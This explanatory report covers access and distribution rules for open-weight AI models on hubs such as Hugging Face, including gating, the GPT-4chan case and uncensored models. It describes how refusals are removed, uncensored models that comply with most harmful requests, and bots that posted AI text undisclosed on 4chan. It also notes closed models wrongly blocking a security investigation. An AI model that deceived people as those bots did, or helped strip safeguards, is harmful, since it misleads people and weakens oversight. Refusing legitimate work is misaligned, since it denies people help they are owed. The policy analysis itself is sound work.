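# Access and distribution rules for open-weight AI models with known hazardous capabilities

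## How open-weight models are distributed and who can restrict them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Most people get such models from a hub, a website that hosts models for public download. Hugging Face is the most widely used hub, and Civitai specialises in image models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests.

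Some models on hubs can help a person do serious harm. Some developers intended this, or at least removed the safeguards on purpose. Others trained a generally capable model that can also do something dangerous, such as find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Hubs, developers and governments therefore have to decide who may host, sell access to, study and publish such models. What they can enforce depends on what a download contains and who handles it.

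### What a download contains

Weights are numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. A large language model has billions of them. Developers usually then train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it declines to write malware, for example. This refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities. It generally doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer a refused request, and further training can undo it. The operator of a closed model can also screen requests and answers with filters, but these are separate programs on the operator's servers, so someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without filters.

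The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the open release of a model's weights irreversible because no one can delete every copy that people have made. The developer also cannot see what users do with their copies, since the model runs on their hardware. The operator of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, but an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

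Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove the safeguards of open-weight models, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, therefore goes somewhat too far when he describes these safeguards as "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers can also keep hazardous material out of the training data, so attackers have less to recover. Such filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. It is uncertain how well any of these methods would work against real attackers.

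Releasing weights has large benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money build on one. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and many more researchers can look for flaws. Closed models' safeguards also sometimes hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because leading closed models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reported. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while conceding "real and distinct risks".

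Bengio and colleagues list several risks of open models, chiefly that users can remove the safeguards. They add that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and that companies that build an open model into their products inherit its faults. It is also unclear who should be responsible for harm when one party publishes a model and another alters it.

### Models made unsafe and models that are hazardous anyway

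A deliberately unsafe model has been trained or altered to behave harmfully or to stop refusing harmful requests. In a 2024 response to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Hugging Face compared systems designed for harassment or for making sexual images of people without their consent to malware, and distinguished them from systems with both good and bad uses. The code-hosting site GitHub's policy *Synthetic media and AI tools* similarly bars projects that are designed for or promote certain abuses, and GitHub's reviewers look at how a project is configured and marketed.

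A model has a hazardous capability if it could materially help someone cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or with a biological weapon, whatever its maker intended. This may not be clear from the model's name or marketing, so someone has to test it.

The two classes overlap, since anyone can remove the refusals from a capable model, but they call for different rules. No test for catastrophic capabilities would flag a small model that produces sexual images of one real woman. A hub that judges models only by their purpose would have no grounds to act against a well-documented research model that could help design a pathogen. Removing refusals also does not make a weak model more capable. Developers call a language model "uncensored" when they have altered it so that it no longer refuses requests, and such a model is about as dangerous as the original model's abilities allow.

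### From withholding to open download

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with their code and training data and no restrictions on use. Two further arrangements matter for hazardous models. Gated downloads require users to log in and accept conditions, while managed access is limited to people whose identity and purpose have been checked.

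| Arrangement | What the user gets | Example | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing | Google's Flamingo | Everything |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the provider's servers | Midjourney v7, Claude 4 | Filter, log, ban users, change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Further training of the model on the provider's servers | GPT-5 | The same, and screen the training examples |
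| Managed access | Hosted use or the weights, after a check of identity and purpose | A laboratory known to the developer | Depends on whether the user holds the weights |
| Gated download | The weights, after login and acceptance of conditions | Llama 2 at its first release | Refuse further downloads |
| Open download | The weights | DeepSeek R1 | Take down its own page or publish a new version |

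A single scale of access leaves out some of the options. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) split an access decision into which part of the model is offered, what people may do with it, and who may use it. A developer could, for example, offer the public a chat window and give the weights to a few vetted researchers. They see risks in both loose and tight access. Loose access can spread an unsafe model worldwide permanently, while tight access can delay safety research and concentrate power in a few companies. They also complain that the field has little data for weighing these risks against each other.

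### How a gated download works

A model's authors can turn on a gate in its Hugging Face settings, but the gate is off by default. To get the files of a gated model, a user must log in and agree to share a username and email address with the authors, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models* documentation. The authors can also ask for details such as the user's company, country, or intended use (chosen from a menu), or ask the user to tick a box promising non-commercial use.

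Under automatic approval, the default, users get the files as soon as they submit the form. Under manual approval, the request stays pending until the authors accept or reject it, and a rejected user cannot ask again. Authors can also screen users outside Hugging Face, as Meta did for the initial release of Llama 2 by having people apply on its own website. Access is granted to individuals rather than whole organisations. Under Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, one accepted request gives a user access to every model and dataset in a collection, including any added later.

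Some model authors use manual approval to screen users seriously. In *Gated Models*, a post on the company's forum, a maintainer of medical models from Stanford's Shah Lab describes a form that asks for details such as valid ethics training. But authors do this screening themselves. The standard procedure doesn't verify users' identities or answers, and a promise not to misuse the model doesn't prevent misuse. Authors can also choose to block users in the European Union, but the block relies on IP addresses, which are weak evidence of location. They can revoke anyone's access at any time, but this only stops future downloads, and the person keeps any files they already have. A gated download with automatic approval is therefore much closer to an open download than to managed access.

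### One model from developer to paid service

Suppose a company trains Larch, a language model with 70 billion weights that is good at finding flaws in software, and teaches it to refuse requests for attack code. The company can still prevent access altogether, which no one later in the distribution chain can do. At this point it can withhold Larch, offer hosted access, let outside auditors examine it before release, or release it in stages to larger and larger groups, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

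The company uploads Larch to Hugging Face without restricting access. Most models there can be downloaded without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, so copies usually aren't tied to a registered user. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026) quotes a clause under which an author who makes a repository public grants every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to reproduce, distribute and adapt its contents through Hugging Face's services.

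The hub still has some power to restrict Larch. Any user can report the model, which opens a public discussion. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers lowering its visibility, asking its authors to make it private, or gating it. It can also remove models that break its content policy. However, it cannot monitor how people use the models they download. Hugging Face told the NTIA that hubs set their rules for models, not for uses. Hubs could vet uploaders, but Clubic notes that this would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that open source would become more closed just as it has won wide public support.

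Next, a hobbyist downloads Larch, trains its refusals away and uploads the result as Larch Free. This is a derivative, a model made from another by further training, merging, compression or other alteration. Its new page starts without a gate, even if the original had one. Larch's developer can object if its licence forbids such changes, though many licences do not. The hub can take the page down, but it may not. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others in place.

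A second user then compresses Larch Free by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 35, so the model runs on much cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. Quantization is common, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that developers upload quantized versions themselves, but it gives moderators another file to find, perhaps under another name. Even if the hub finds and removes both versions, copies may survive on other sites, on private disks or on torrents, where users pass files directly to one another and no central host can delete them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how, when Civitai banned models of real people, its users organised to save them and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

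Finally, a company loads the compressed copy onto its servers and sells hosted access to it. This is a normal business; Fireworks, for example, runs other people's open models for thousands of developers. According to *Deploy gated model*, a guide from the cloud provider Exoscale, a customer importing a gated model supplies a Hugging Face access token, and after that Exoscale uses its own stored copy. If the model's publisher later withdrew that customer's access on Hugging Face, the stored copy would apparently keep working.

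At this last step somebody can monitor use again. The seller can log and limit requests, filter answers and ban customers. But Larch's developer no longer has these powers, and the seller may see no reason to use them. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face about its Spaces, web applications that people run on the hub itself. The letter cited a review of nearly 500 Spaces in which researchers found evidence of output moderation in only three percent. Outside firms also have leverage, because a seller needs servers and a way to take payments. Pressure from payment processors led Civitai to its ban.

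Even if all of these parties acted, people with their own copies could keep using them. Bengio and colleagues still judge removal from a hub to be a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Making a model harder to find should therefore prevent a good part of the harm done by thousands of casual users, such as making sexual images of classmates, but it offers much less protection against harm that one determined group could cause.

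### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

People often judge whether Larch's developer should have released it at all by the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. It is difficult to decide what to include in the baseline, the risk without the release.

In an invented example, an unskilled attacker has a 4 percent chance of breaking into a small company's network with search engines and ordinary hacking tools. The chance rises to 9 percent with the best open-weight model already on the hubs, and to 10 percent with Larch after its refusals are removed. Larch therefore adds six percentage points over ordinary tools and one over the existing open model.

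How much risk Larch adds also depends on whether the comparison counts the monitoring of closed models. Suppose a leading closed model would give the attacker a 14 percent chance if it answered everything, but its provider catches enough misuse to lower that to 6 percent. Larch then adds nothing if the monitoring is ignored, and four percentage points if it is counted. Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in the matter, argued to the NTIA that open weights can be riskier than an API when misuse requires fine-tuning that the API does not offer, when software can easily recognise malicious content, and when the safeguards withstand basic evasion. It is right that monitoring should count only as far as it works. But a provider can also act after misuse has occurred, as Anthropic did when it banned and reported accounts that had misused its models. A publisher of downloadable weights can't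 ban users this way because they don't need accounts to run the model.

For a developer deciding about Larch alone, the sensible baseline is the best option attackers actually have, which here is the open model at 9 percent. Against that baseline, Larch adds one percentage point. That increase may shrink if a rival is about to publish something similar; Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. But a government writing a rule for all developers has to consider the whole series of releases. Earlier releases account for the five points between ordinary tools and the existing open model, and each may have added only one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable when measured against the previous release, can compound into a large one.

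## GPT-4chan and the first decision to block a model for what it was trained to do

In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a small language model that a YouTuber had trained to write like the users of a racist message board. Hugging Face acted because of the text the model produced; nobody thought it could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Much of the reasoning is public because Hugging Face staff debated the decision with the model's author and his critics on the model's page.

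### The model and the bots

Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI research on YouTube, made GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights, on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. He used 134.5 million posts, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022). Academic researchers had already published the posts to help others study 4chan, so anyone could download both the base model and the data.

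Kilcher then had ten bots post the model's output on /pol/ without telling the users. The bots posted about 30,000 messages over two 24-hour periods, around a tenth of all posts on the board. Some users suspected that a government agent or a team of people was behind the messages. The bots' empty posts eventually exposed them. The model was imitating users who post only a picture, but the bots couldn't upload pictures.

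On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project. Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, recounts in The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher also released the weights on Hugging Face, code for running the model on a server, and a website where people could try it. Kilcher did not release the code for the bots.

*GPT-4chan*, the model card Kilcher wrote under the username ykilcher, lists the offensive output that users should expect, including racism, sexism and antisemitism. He strongly recommends against deploying the model in the real world unless the deployer understands its behaviour and strictly limits the deployment. He also suggests using it to study anonymous forums or to detect toxic text. A researcher could compare the probabilities that GPT-4chan and GPT-J assign to the same sentence, and a much higher probability from GPT-4chan would suggest that the sentence is toxic.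 Kilcher does not mention in the card that he had already deployed the model on a live forum.

### From a disabled demo to an indefinite block

Within days, critics objected on the model's page. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied in the first discussion thread, KCramer's *Decision to Post*, that the company had decided after "a lot of internal debate" to keep the model available on two conditions. The model card and the video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the demo that let visitors try it in their browser had to be off. Delangue thought it useful to see how a model trained on such data would behave and compare with others. He also hoped the model would help researchers analyse forums like 4chan, whose text sometimes ends up in the training data of large models.

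Disabling the demo did little to reduce the main risk. One commenter pointed out that someone with the weights can automatically generate and spread far more text than a visitor typing into a demo, and suggested suspending downloads until Hugging Face finished the gate it was building. Hugging Face instead left downloads open and rushed out a first version of the gate on 7 June. The company soon blocked all downloads, according to Delangue's comments to Vice in the report reprinted by the AI Incident Database as *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022).

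The Gradient reports that people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by then. The number of people who downloaded it may be lower, since one person can download it more than once.

Kilcher opened a second thread, *Conditions for availability*, to ask how he could get the model back. He accepted that Hugging Face could refuse to host it and offered to agree to any conditions. A staff member answered that the team had weighed open and reproducible research against the spread of racist, sexist and similar content "that directly hurts people". The team had first tried to work out changes with Kilcher but ran out of time, then decided that the concern about harmful content outweighed openness. The staff did not cite a written rule for the decision; Hugging Face's content policy on such models came later.

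After more internal discussion, the team blocked the model indefinitely. The staff member who announced this wrote that they could see the research interest, but had found no licence or gate that would ensure others used the model only for research. That standard is too strict to apply generally, because no gate can ensure this for any model. A hub that applied it literally would have to give up gated downloads. The standard makes more sense if the team also thought GPT-4chan had little research value, but they did not argue this.

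The same staff member disclosed that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, and wrote that the company should have asked him to delay it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face wrote on Twitter that the gating feature "was just not ready at the time". Kilcher's early contact was the company's biggest missed opportunity, because there were no public copies yet and he was willing to discuss how to release the model. Delangue had also written that the company would have tried to discourage Kilcher if he had asked, but that remark was about the bots, not the upload.

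### Objections to the bots and to the release

Much of the criticism concerned the bots. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent, on a forum that many teenagers use. Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that nobody on 4chan had been hurt. But he deceived the users of /pol/, even if he is right that they expect abuse, and he had no way of knowing how 30,000 posts had affected their readers.

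Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford condemned the project in an open letter (Liang and Reich, 2022), which had 360 signatories by 5 July, including many prominent AI researchers. They wrote that Kilcher's decision to deploy the bot "does not meet any test of reasonableness", but accepted that training a model on toxic speech can be reasonable, for example to detect such speech. They took no position on whether a hub should host the weights. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes the letter as a censure of the model's release, but the letter's text doesn't support that description.

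The distinction matters because a hub can restrict a release but could not have stopped these bots, since Kilcher had the weights before he uploaded them. Oakden-Rayner didn't object to making and testing the model. She objected to the release because it let anyone repeat what Kilcher had done. The bots are good evidence of what a repeat could do on 4chan, where one person produced a tenth of a busy board's posts. They are weaker evidence about other sites. Kilcher argued that his method wouldn't work on most websites, which require users to log in, and that even 4chan had blocked him.

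After the exchange, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. Hubs that rely on users to report models in public should expect some people to stay silent for fear of similar abuse.

### Whether existing models could do the same harm

Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete harm from the model's availability that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" could not cause. This was a fair question about marginal risk. But he also wanted an example that had already happened, only days after the release, and it would be hard to trace an anonymous post to a particular model. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was so foreseeable that nobody should have to wait for it.

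Kilcher's own results count against the comparison with swear words. He was pleased that his bots could respond to context, and some users insisted that they were human. GPT-J is a better comparison, since anyone with the skill and the hardware could have trained it on the same posts. Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that Kilcher had done this work for people who can program but know little about AI. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. He also told Vice that it was hard to make the model say anything targeted, but it was abusive without any such effort. When Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, gave it four harmless tweets, three of the responses were "off the rails". One was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

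The release therefore added some risk, mainly by saving people the work of training their own model. But Kilcher's argument also weakens his case for keeping the model available. If a harasser could easily train a similar model, so could a research group, and researchers lost little when Hugging Face blocked this one.

### What the TruthfulQA score shows

Kilcher's main scientific claim was that GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. He said in his video that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model". Delangue gave the result as one of his reasons for hosting the model.

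A higher score on this benchmark can have little to do with truthfulness. Suppose a question has four possible answers, one of them a popular myth. Random guessing is right 25 percent of the time, but a model that has learned the myth from human writing might be right only 20 percent of the time. If further training makes the model forget some myths and answer more randomly, its score rises towards 25 percent even though it has learned nothing. Kurenkov thinks this most likely happened with GPT-4chan, because it still scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice questions. It also did better when it wrote its own answers, but that test counts an irrelevant or evasive answer as truthful.

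For *Yotsuba*, a later remake, frzr-labs trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a newer open-weight model, on a cleaned version of the same posts. The model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.3 to 48.5. The different base model makes the comparison imperfect, but the result suggests that training on 4chan does not reliably raise the score, let alone make a model more truthful.

Vee considers the result a legitimate contribution to research because it exposed a weakness in the benchmark. That seems fair, but Kilcher could have reported the score without giving everyone the weights. Researchers who wanted to check the score could have asked him for a copy, which is how he already handled his logs of the bots' conversations.

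### The comparison with medical data

Oakden-Rayner proposed a more formal version of access on request. In medicine, she wrote, researchers who want a sensitive dataset commonly register, describe their planned research and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. For MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, they must also take a course in research ethics. She wanted Hugging Face, as the "model custodian", to review the models it hosts for possible harm and put harmful ones behind approval or usage agreements, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*.

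With such a system, Hugging Face would have known who had the model and why, and people who were merely curious would have been put off. The comparison with medical data agreements is weaker in other respects. Those agreements mainly protect the patients in the dataset, whereas the people at risk from GPT-4chan are strangers who might read its output. An agreement also deters more when the signer has an employer or ethics board that could punish a breach. Kilcher worked outside any institution, as many hub users do, and admitting only institutional researchers would exclude honest amateurs too. Hugging Face would also have had to pay people to read the applications.

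Misuse would also have been difficult to define. Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled*, the notice that replaced the files, defines it as intentionally generating harmful content "on all websites where bots are prohibited". Kilcher had reasonably objected to tying misuse to other websites' terms, since under this wording a hate campaign on a site that allows bots would not count. He also opposed a proposed ban on all experiments with humans because it could rule out good uses of the model.

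These problems are real, but they don't justify Hugging Face's stated reason for the indefinite block. Medical data agreements can't ensure proper use either, but medical researchers accept them because they make misuse less likely and easier to punish. A similar agreement would have achieved little for GPT-4chan by the time of the block, since copies were already public. If Hugging Face had set one up when Kilcher first contacted it, researchers could have had the model without most of the 1,400 downloads.

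### Copies outside the hub

A public archive lists one copy, *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), as published at 01:56 on 7 June, apparently some hours before the gate. Participants in the thread drew different conclusions from the model's spread. João Gui, whom The Algorithmic Bridge identifies as a researcher at the AI company Cohere, saw the first thousand downloads as a reason to remove the weights quickly, before others used them for harassment. Another commenter asked what would stop people from training their own version, and called the restriction "kind of like a pointless endeavor".

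The second commenter was right about determined users, but the block could still deter casual ones. Kilcher's video had about 143,000 views when Kurenkov wrote. After the block, a viewer who wanted the model had to search for a copy and trust whoever had uploaded it. It is unknown how many people gave up.

Kilcher next asked whether he could link to another download source from the model card. A staff member's intuition was that he could not, since this would defeat the purpose of limiting access. With a direct link, the block would have done almost nothing to stop casual users. Kilcher then asked about the card's existing link to the project's website, which might explain how to get the model, and about its checksums, short codes that let people verify that a copied file is unaltered. The card still contains both. The checksums reveal that copies exist, but they are easier to defend than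 a direct link because model files in this format can carry malicious code.

Other developers have since put similar models on Hugging Face. v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, also trained on 4chan data, has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and apparently no gate. frzr-labs, which developed Yotsuba, chose something closer to Oakden-Rayner's proposal. It reviews each request, promises access only to "verifiably legitimate" researchers, institutions and safety teams, and forbids users to show the model's output to anyone who hasn't consented. It also lets the public try the model on its own website. Hugging Face first responded to GPT-4chan in the opposite way, by disabling the demo and leaving the weights open. The Yotsuba arrangement is safer because frzr-labs keeps control of the demo.

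## Uncensored language models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan because of the text it produced. The hub now hosts thousands of uncensored language models. Their makers call many of them "abliterated", after a common method of removing refusals. Almost anyone with a computer can now afford to use this method.

The label "uncensored" is mostly accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 altered models with unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or criminal instructions. The models complied with 80.0 percent of them on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unaltered models. Altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion. These figures measure only how often the models complied, and a small model's answer may still be wrong.

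### Why the counts differ

Published counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from about 6,000 to nearly 12,000. Oddly, the largest counts are the oldest. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, puts the number of abliterated models at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods. Stokel-Walker gives a count of more than 6,500 for July 2026, including models with other tags such as "uncensored". The extra tags should have added more than a few hundred models, so the two counts may come from different search methods, or many models may carry several tags.

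*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories (a repository is a page and the files published with it) by searching names, tags and model cards for 18 terms. One term, "roleplay", also matches models made for interactive fiction, some of which may still refuse other requests.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest count of uncensored models, 11,598. The researchers mapped how 17,104 language models and their training datasets derived from one another. Starting from about 1,200 known uncensored models, they used machine learning to infer which others were uncensored. For example, a model that descends from an uncensored one and was trained further on harmful text is probably uncensored too. This method can find models whose pages don't mention safeguards. The researchers then tested a random sample of 84 of the 11,598 models, and all 84 were uncensored.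 With 95 percent confidence, the share of false positives is below about 3.5 percent, or some 400 models.

Lin and colleagues also use a wider definition that includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose base model from the French company Mistral. Developers have not yet trained base models to act as assistants, so nobody had to remove this one's refusals. Their count is better for estimating how many models would answer a harmful request, while the counts of abliterated models are better for estimating how many uploads come from people who removed refusals on purpose. By either count, uncensored models are under one percent of the more than two million models that Hugging Face hosts.

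Repositories also outnumber distinct models, because people upload compressed copies of the same model. Downloads are an even worse measure of users, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone who runs a model on a new cloud server each day may download it each time. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals counts over 3,500 models made with it, with more than 13 million downloads, according to The Insider's summary of Financial Times reporting.

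*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top five percent of uploaders account for over 60 percent of downloads of uncensored models. Hugging Face could therefore cover most of these downloads by reviewing a fairly small number of accounts.

### What the content policy says

Hugging Face updated its content policy in June 2023, a year after it blocked GPT-4chan. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company named consent as a core value and promised to intervene in conflicts between users and model authors "only when necessary". The policy is part of the terms of service, so it binds everyone who uses the hub (ConductAtlas, *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service as Binding Agreement*).

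The policy's rules on cyberattacks ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Moderators could apply the ban on generating malicious code only to models built to write malware, or to any model that writes malware on request, which would include most capable uncensored models and some ordinary ones.

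Other clauses restrict terrorist content, harassment, content that promotes hate speech, and any sexual content involving minors, as ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* shows. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. None of these clauses mentions refusals or safeguards, but Lin and colleagues write that developers who upload uncensored models violate the policy. They may be right if the bans cover everything a model could produce, though Hugging Face evidently doesn't enforce the bans that way.

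Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use a model to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material before they upload it, according to a copy of the policy that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026. ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users, so it may not bind anyone else. Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports a similar change to Hugging Face's terms in connection with work by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. If the duty applies to everyone, it is the hardest part of the policy to reconcile with uncensored models, because refusal training is an obvious way to reduce this risk and the uploader has deliberately undone it.

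Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other content in response to "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", in a clause that appears in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. The company could therefore restrict uncensored models without changing its policy. The clause again gives consent as the guiding value. Consent is a good basis for acting against sexual images of real people, but is less helpful for a text model that its users chose because it doesn't refuse.

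After reviewing a report, Hugging Face staff can stop ranking the content, restrict interactions with it, tag it "Not For All Audiences", or ask the author to change it, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. They can also disable the content or suspend the author's account. Authors who disagree can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

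According to Hugging Face, the "Not For All Audiences" tag makes visitors click through a warning before they see the page. The warning is sensible for people who come across a model by accident, but it won't deter someone who searched for an uncensored one. Gating a model at least ties each download to an account. Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face intervenes only when users report a model.

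### The model that Hugging Face removed

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model. The uploader had marketed the altered version for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker reported this on 11 November, the same uploader still had other uncensored models on the site. One was also a version of GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions to get its files. The uploader claims this version refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

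Other uploaders' models also remained, including some they openly advertised for offensive cybersecurity. One model's creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types).

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others up. It had been more open in 2022, when its staff publicly explained the GPT-4chan decision to the model's author. Without an explanation, uploaders can't tell whether the company objected to the model or to its description. The removed model may also have been the only one that anyone reported.

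Stokel-Walker considers Hugging Face's handling of its policy an even bigger issue since Nvidia bought the company. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep distribution open because it sells the chips on which many people run open models, and it signed the July letter defending open weights. But it also has a large business to protect from scandal, so it is hard to predict whether Hugging Face will become stricter.

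### Models advertised for harm and models that don't refuse

Hugging Face may be distinguishing between models that their makers advertise for harm and models that merely don't refuse requests. An uploader could publish the same altered weights on two pages, advertising help with breaking into networks on one and describing the model only as unrestricted on the other. If Hugging Face removed only the first page, anyone could still get the model from the second and use it for the same attacks.

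Removing the first page would still do some good, because people who want to attack networks will search for models advertised for that purpose, and inexperienced attackers may not know which unrestricted model to use instead. The advertisement is also evidence of the uploader's purpose, which matters under a policy that bans content "designed to" break into systems. Sometimes the advertised model really is different, because its maker has trained it further on attacks as well as removing its refusals.

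But uploaders can easily avoid a rule about advertising by writing a vaguer description. This would make the model harder to find for criminals, but also for moderators and researchers. The rule can also catch legitimate work. "Offensive security" is the profession of breaking into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, so an uploader who uses the phrase may be advertising to its practitioners.

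GitHub has a similar rule that is worded more broadly in one way, since it bars projects that even "suggest in any way" the use of AI tools for certain abuses. However, the rule covers only sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and sexual media of people without their consent, so it would not apply to a model for cyberattacks.

A better rule would also depend on what the original model can do. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write working programs to exploit known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its safeguards. An uncensored version of GLM-5.3 with a bland description is therefore probably more dangerous than a small role-play model whose maker boasts that it will write anything.

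Hugging Face could start by requiring manual approval for uncensored versions of the few most capable models and removing those that uploaders advertise for crime. It would have to rely on other organisations' tests to decide which models are capable enough to need approval, and some uploaders would hide a model's origins. Still, these rules would leave most uncensored models alone and let the company's limited staff focus on those that could do the most damage.

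### Arguments for and against hosting them

Security researchers have the clearest need for uncensored models, which they use in red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models also help catch bad actors. Samuel Hunter, director of academic research at NCITE, said police may use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Some cybersecurity firms find these models valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which covers a company that sells hosted access to uncensored models.

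Over-refusal is another reason to host uncensored models. Users complain that ordinary chatbots refuse innocuous requests, as closed models did when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its servers. That episode is a strong argument for open weights but a weaker one for uncensored models, since an ordinary open-weight model may have been enough for the investigation.

The privacy argument for uncensored models is similarly limited, because any open-weight model lets people keep their conversations on their own computers. An uncensored model helps further only if the ordinary model would have refused to discuss the subject.

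The developer of the removal tool makes a more political argument. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what AI models may say, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power permanently. He is right that a few companies strongly influence what hundreds of millions of people can ask. But Hugging Face could gate the most capable uncensored models without reserving them for those companies if it also approved ordinary researchers.

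Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that giving everyone ready-made models is different, and he called the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". This is the best argument against hosting the models, since removing them from a hub mainly deters casual users.

Hunter worries more about the tone of the answers than the information in them. He has seen some uncensored models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and he fears the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to. Search engines don't encourage people this way, so comparing the models' answers with information already online misses part of the risk.

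If Hugging Face removed all uncensored models, many would still be available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of those they identified had already spread to five other platforms. The developer of a tool for making uncensored models is also preparing to keep it available if hubs take those models down. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". That seems reasonable for uncensored models as a whole, since most are too weak to add much to what a criminal could already do, but the case for restricting the most capable ones is considerably stronger.

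### Evidence of misuse

Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools to see what people build with uncensored models. They found 188 web applications and identified 543 language models behind them. Of these models, 173 were uncensored, and 52 of the applications used them. The applications offered services such as erotic role-play, uncensored chat, hacking help and malicious code, and some of the role-play involved children. One application reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

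The researchers also found 229 open-source applications on GitHub that used uncensored models, mainly for chat. They found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell.

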